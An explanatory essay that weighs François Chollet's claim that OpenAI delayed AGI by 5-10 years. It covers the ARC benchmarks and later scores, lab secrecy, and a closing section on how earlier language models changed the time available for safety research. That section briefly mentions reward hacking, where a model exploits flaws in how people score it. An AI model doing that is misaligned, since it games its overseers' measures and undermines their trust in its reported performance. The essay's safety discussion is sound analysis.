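François Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said this was because OpenAI had caused leading labs to stop publishing their research, and because excitement about language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He recalled faster progress in 2015 and 2016, when about a thousandth as many people worked on AI but they explored more directions.

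Chollet defines general intelligence as the ability to master any new problem quickly from very little data. He thought language models mostly retrieved patterns they had memorised. For example, they could decode a message with every letter shifted by three or five places, shifts that are common in online examples, but failed with a shift of nine. He thought larger models would be useful and might automate many jobs, but considered them an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI.

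To measure what he thought was missing, Chollet had created ARC, a set of visual puzzles that children could solve but language models could not. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a rule, which the solver has to work out and apply. He expected the solution to be a system that uses neural networks to guide a search for new programs. Patel said optimists expected labs to add deliberate reasoning to language models within a couple of years, by rewarding reasoning that led to correct answers, but Chollet thought adding it would be the hard part.

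OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. Patel had also asked whether a model that scored 80% on ARC within a year would mean AI was on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet replied, although he wanted a model whose training had not anticipated the test. OpenAI's o3 passed 80% that December. It didn't fully meet his condition because its training included public ARC puzzles, and it also used an enormous amount of computing on each answer.

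Models have since done well on harder versions:

- On ARC-AGI-2, four teams scored above 85% in the 2026 competition. The best score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.
- ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% in September 2026 with the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With OpenAI's harness the same model scored 99.9%, as Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special set-up.

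Chollet was right that enlarging models would not be enough. Reasoning, better memory and adapting to each puzzle all helped, and Faisal also credits symbolic reasoning, which is close to what Chollet recommended. But OpenAI added reasoning and memory to language models instead of replacing them. The technology has since produced mathematical proofs and perfect scores on unfamiliar games, so language models don't look like a detour from the path to advanced AI.

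The diversion of effort he cites is real. Ten current and former OpenAI employees told Criddle that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. But this could have delayed AGI by five to ten years only if the neglected research would have reached AGI much sooner than language models will, and there is little sign that it would have.

Labs have also become more secretive. Mike Knoop, who launched the ARC Prize with Chollet, pointed out on the same podcast that the GPT-4 and Gemini papers left out important technical details. This probably slows progress, since each lab has to rediscover what others know, but DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests that the delay is often only months. OpenAI had earlier published a detailed GPT-3 paper, which sped up other labs.

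Chollet worked at Google when he made the claim, and was promoting a prize of more than $1 million for work on his own puzzles. His doubts about language models were sincere and went back years, but he gave the "5-10 years" figure in an interview and offered no calculation for it. People still repeat it. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented it as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models.

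### The value of the lost years for safety research

People who worry about AI risk often value the time before AGI because researchers can use it to learn how to make AGI safe. If OpenAI brought AGI forward, it shortened that time. One reply is that the years before language models were worth little, because researchers had nothing suitable to study and most of their work would have produced nothing useful.

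A participant in the 2023 discussion restated this as a question about preparation time, which starts when researchers can make real technical progress and ends when AGI arrives. If OpenAI brought language models forward by D months and AGI forward by a share f of that, preparation time grew by

(1 − f) × D

If D is 24 months and f is 45%, AGI comes 11 months sooner, but safety researchers still gain 13 months of useful time. If f is 100%, they gain nothing. The participant thought f was probably close to 100%, because language models are impressive and useful enough to drive the development of AGI, and so tend to appear a fairly predictable time before it.

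Christiano agrees that timing matters. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous. They can then observe problems such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score it, instead of speculating about them. His own experience supports this. He had expected certain methods for supervising AI, such as having models debate each other, to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. They turned out to need models about a hundred times larger, and he concedes that researchers could have spent the intervening years on something else.

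Those years still had some value, since the 2017 research on human feedback later proved useful for language models. Christiano also thinks that putting simple methods into practice early taught researchers how to try harder ones. Extra years would also have given the field time to train more people, although he noted that few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018, so losing a week then did little harm.

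An early chatbot can also change what happens during the preparation time. The critic worried that a race between Google and Microsoft would bring in less careful companies and make AI harder to regulate. Others thought large companies might welcome rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow, and visible progress would make the public take the risks more seriously. If earlier attention led to regulation that slowed AI down, f would be lower.

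With the same 24-month head start, safety researchers lost 24 months of work without language models and gained 24 × (1 − f) months of work with them. They gained overall if a month with language models was worth more than 1/(1 − f) months without. That threshold is about 1.8 months if f is 45%, and nearly seven if f is 85%.
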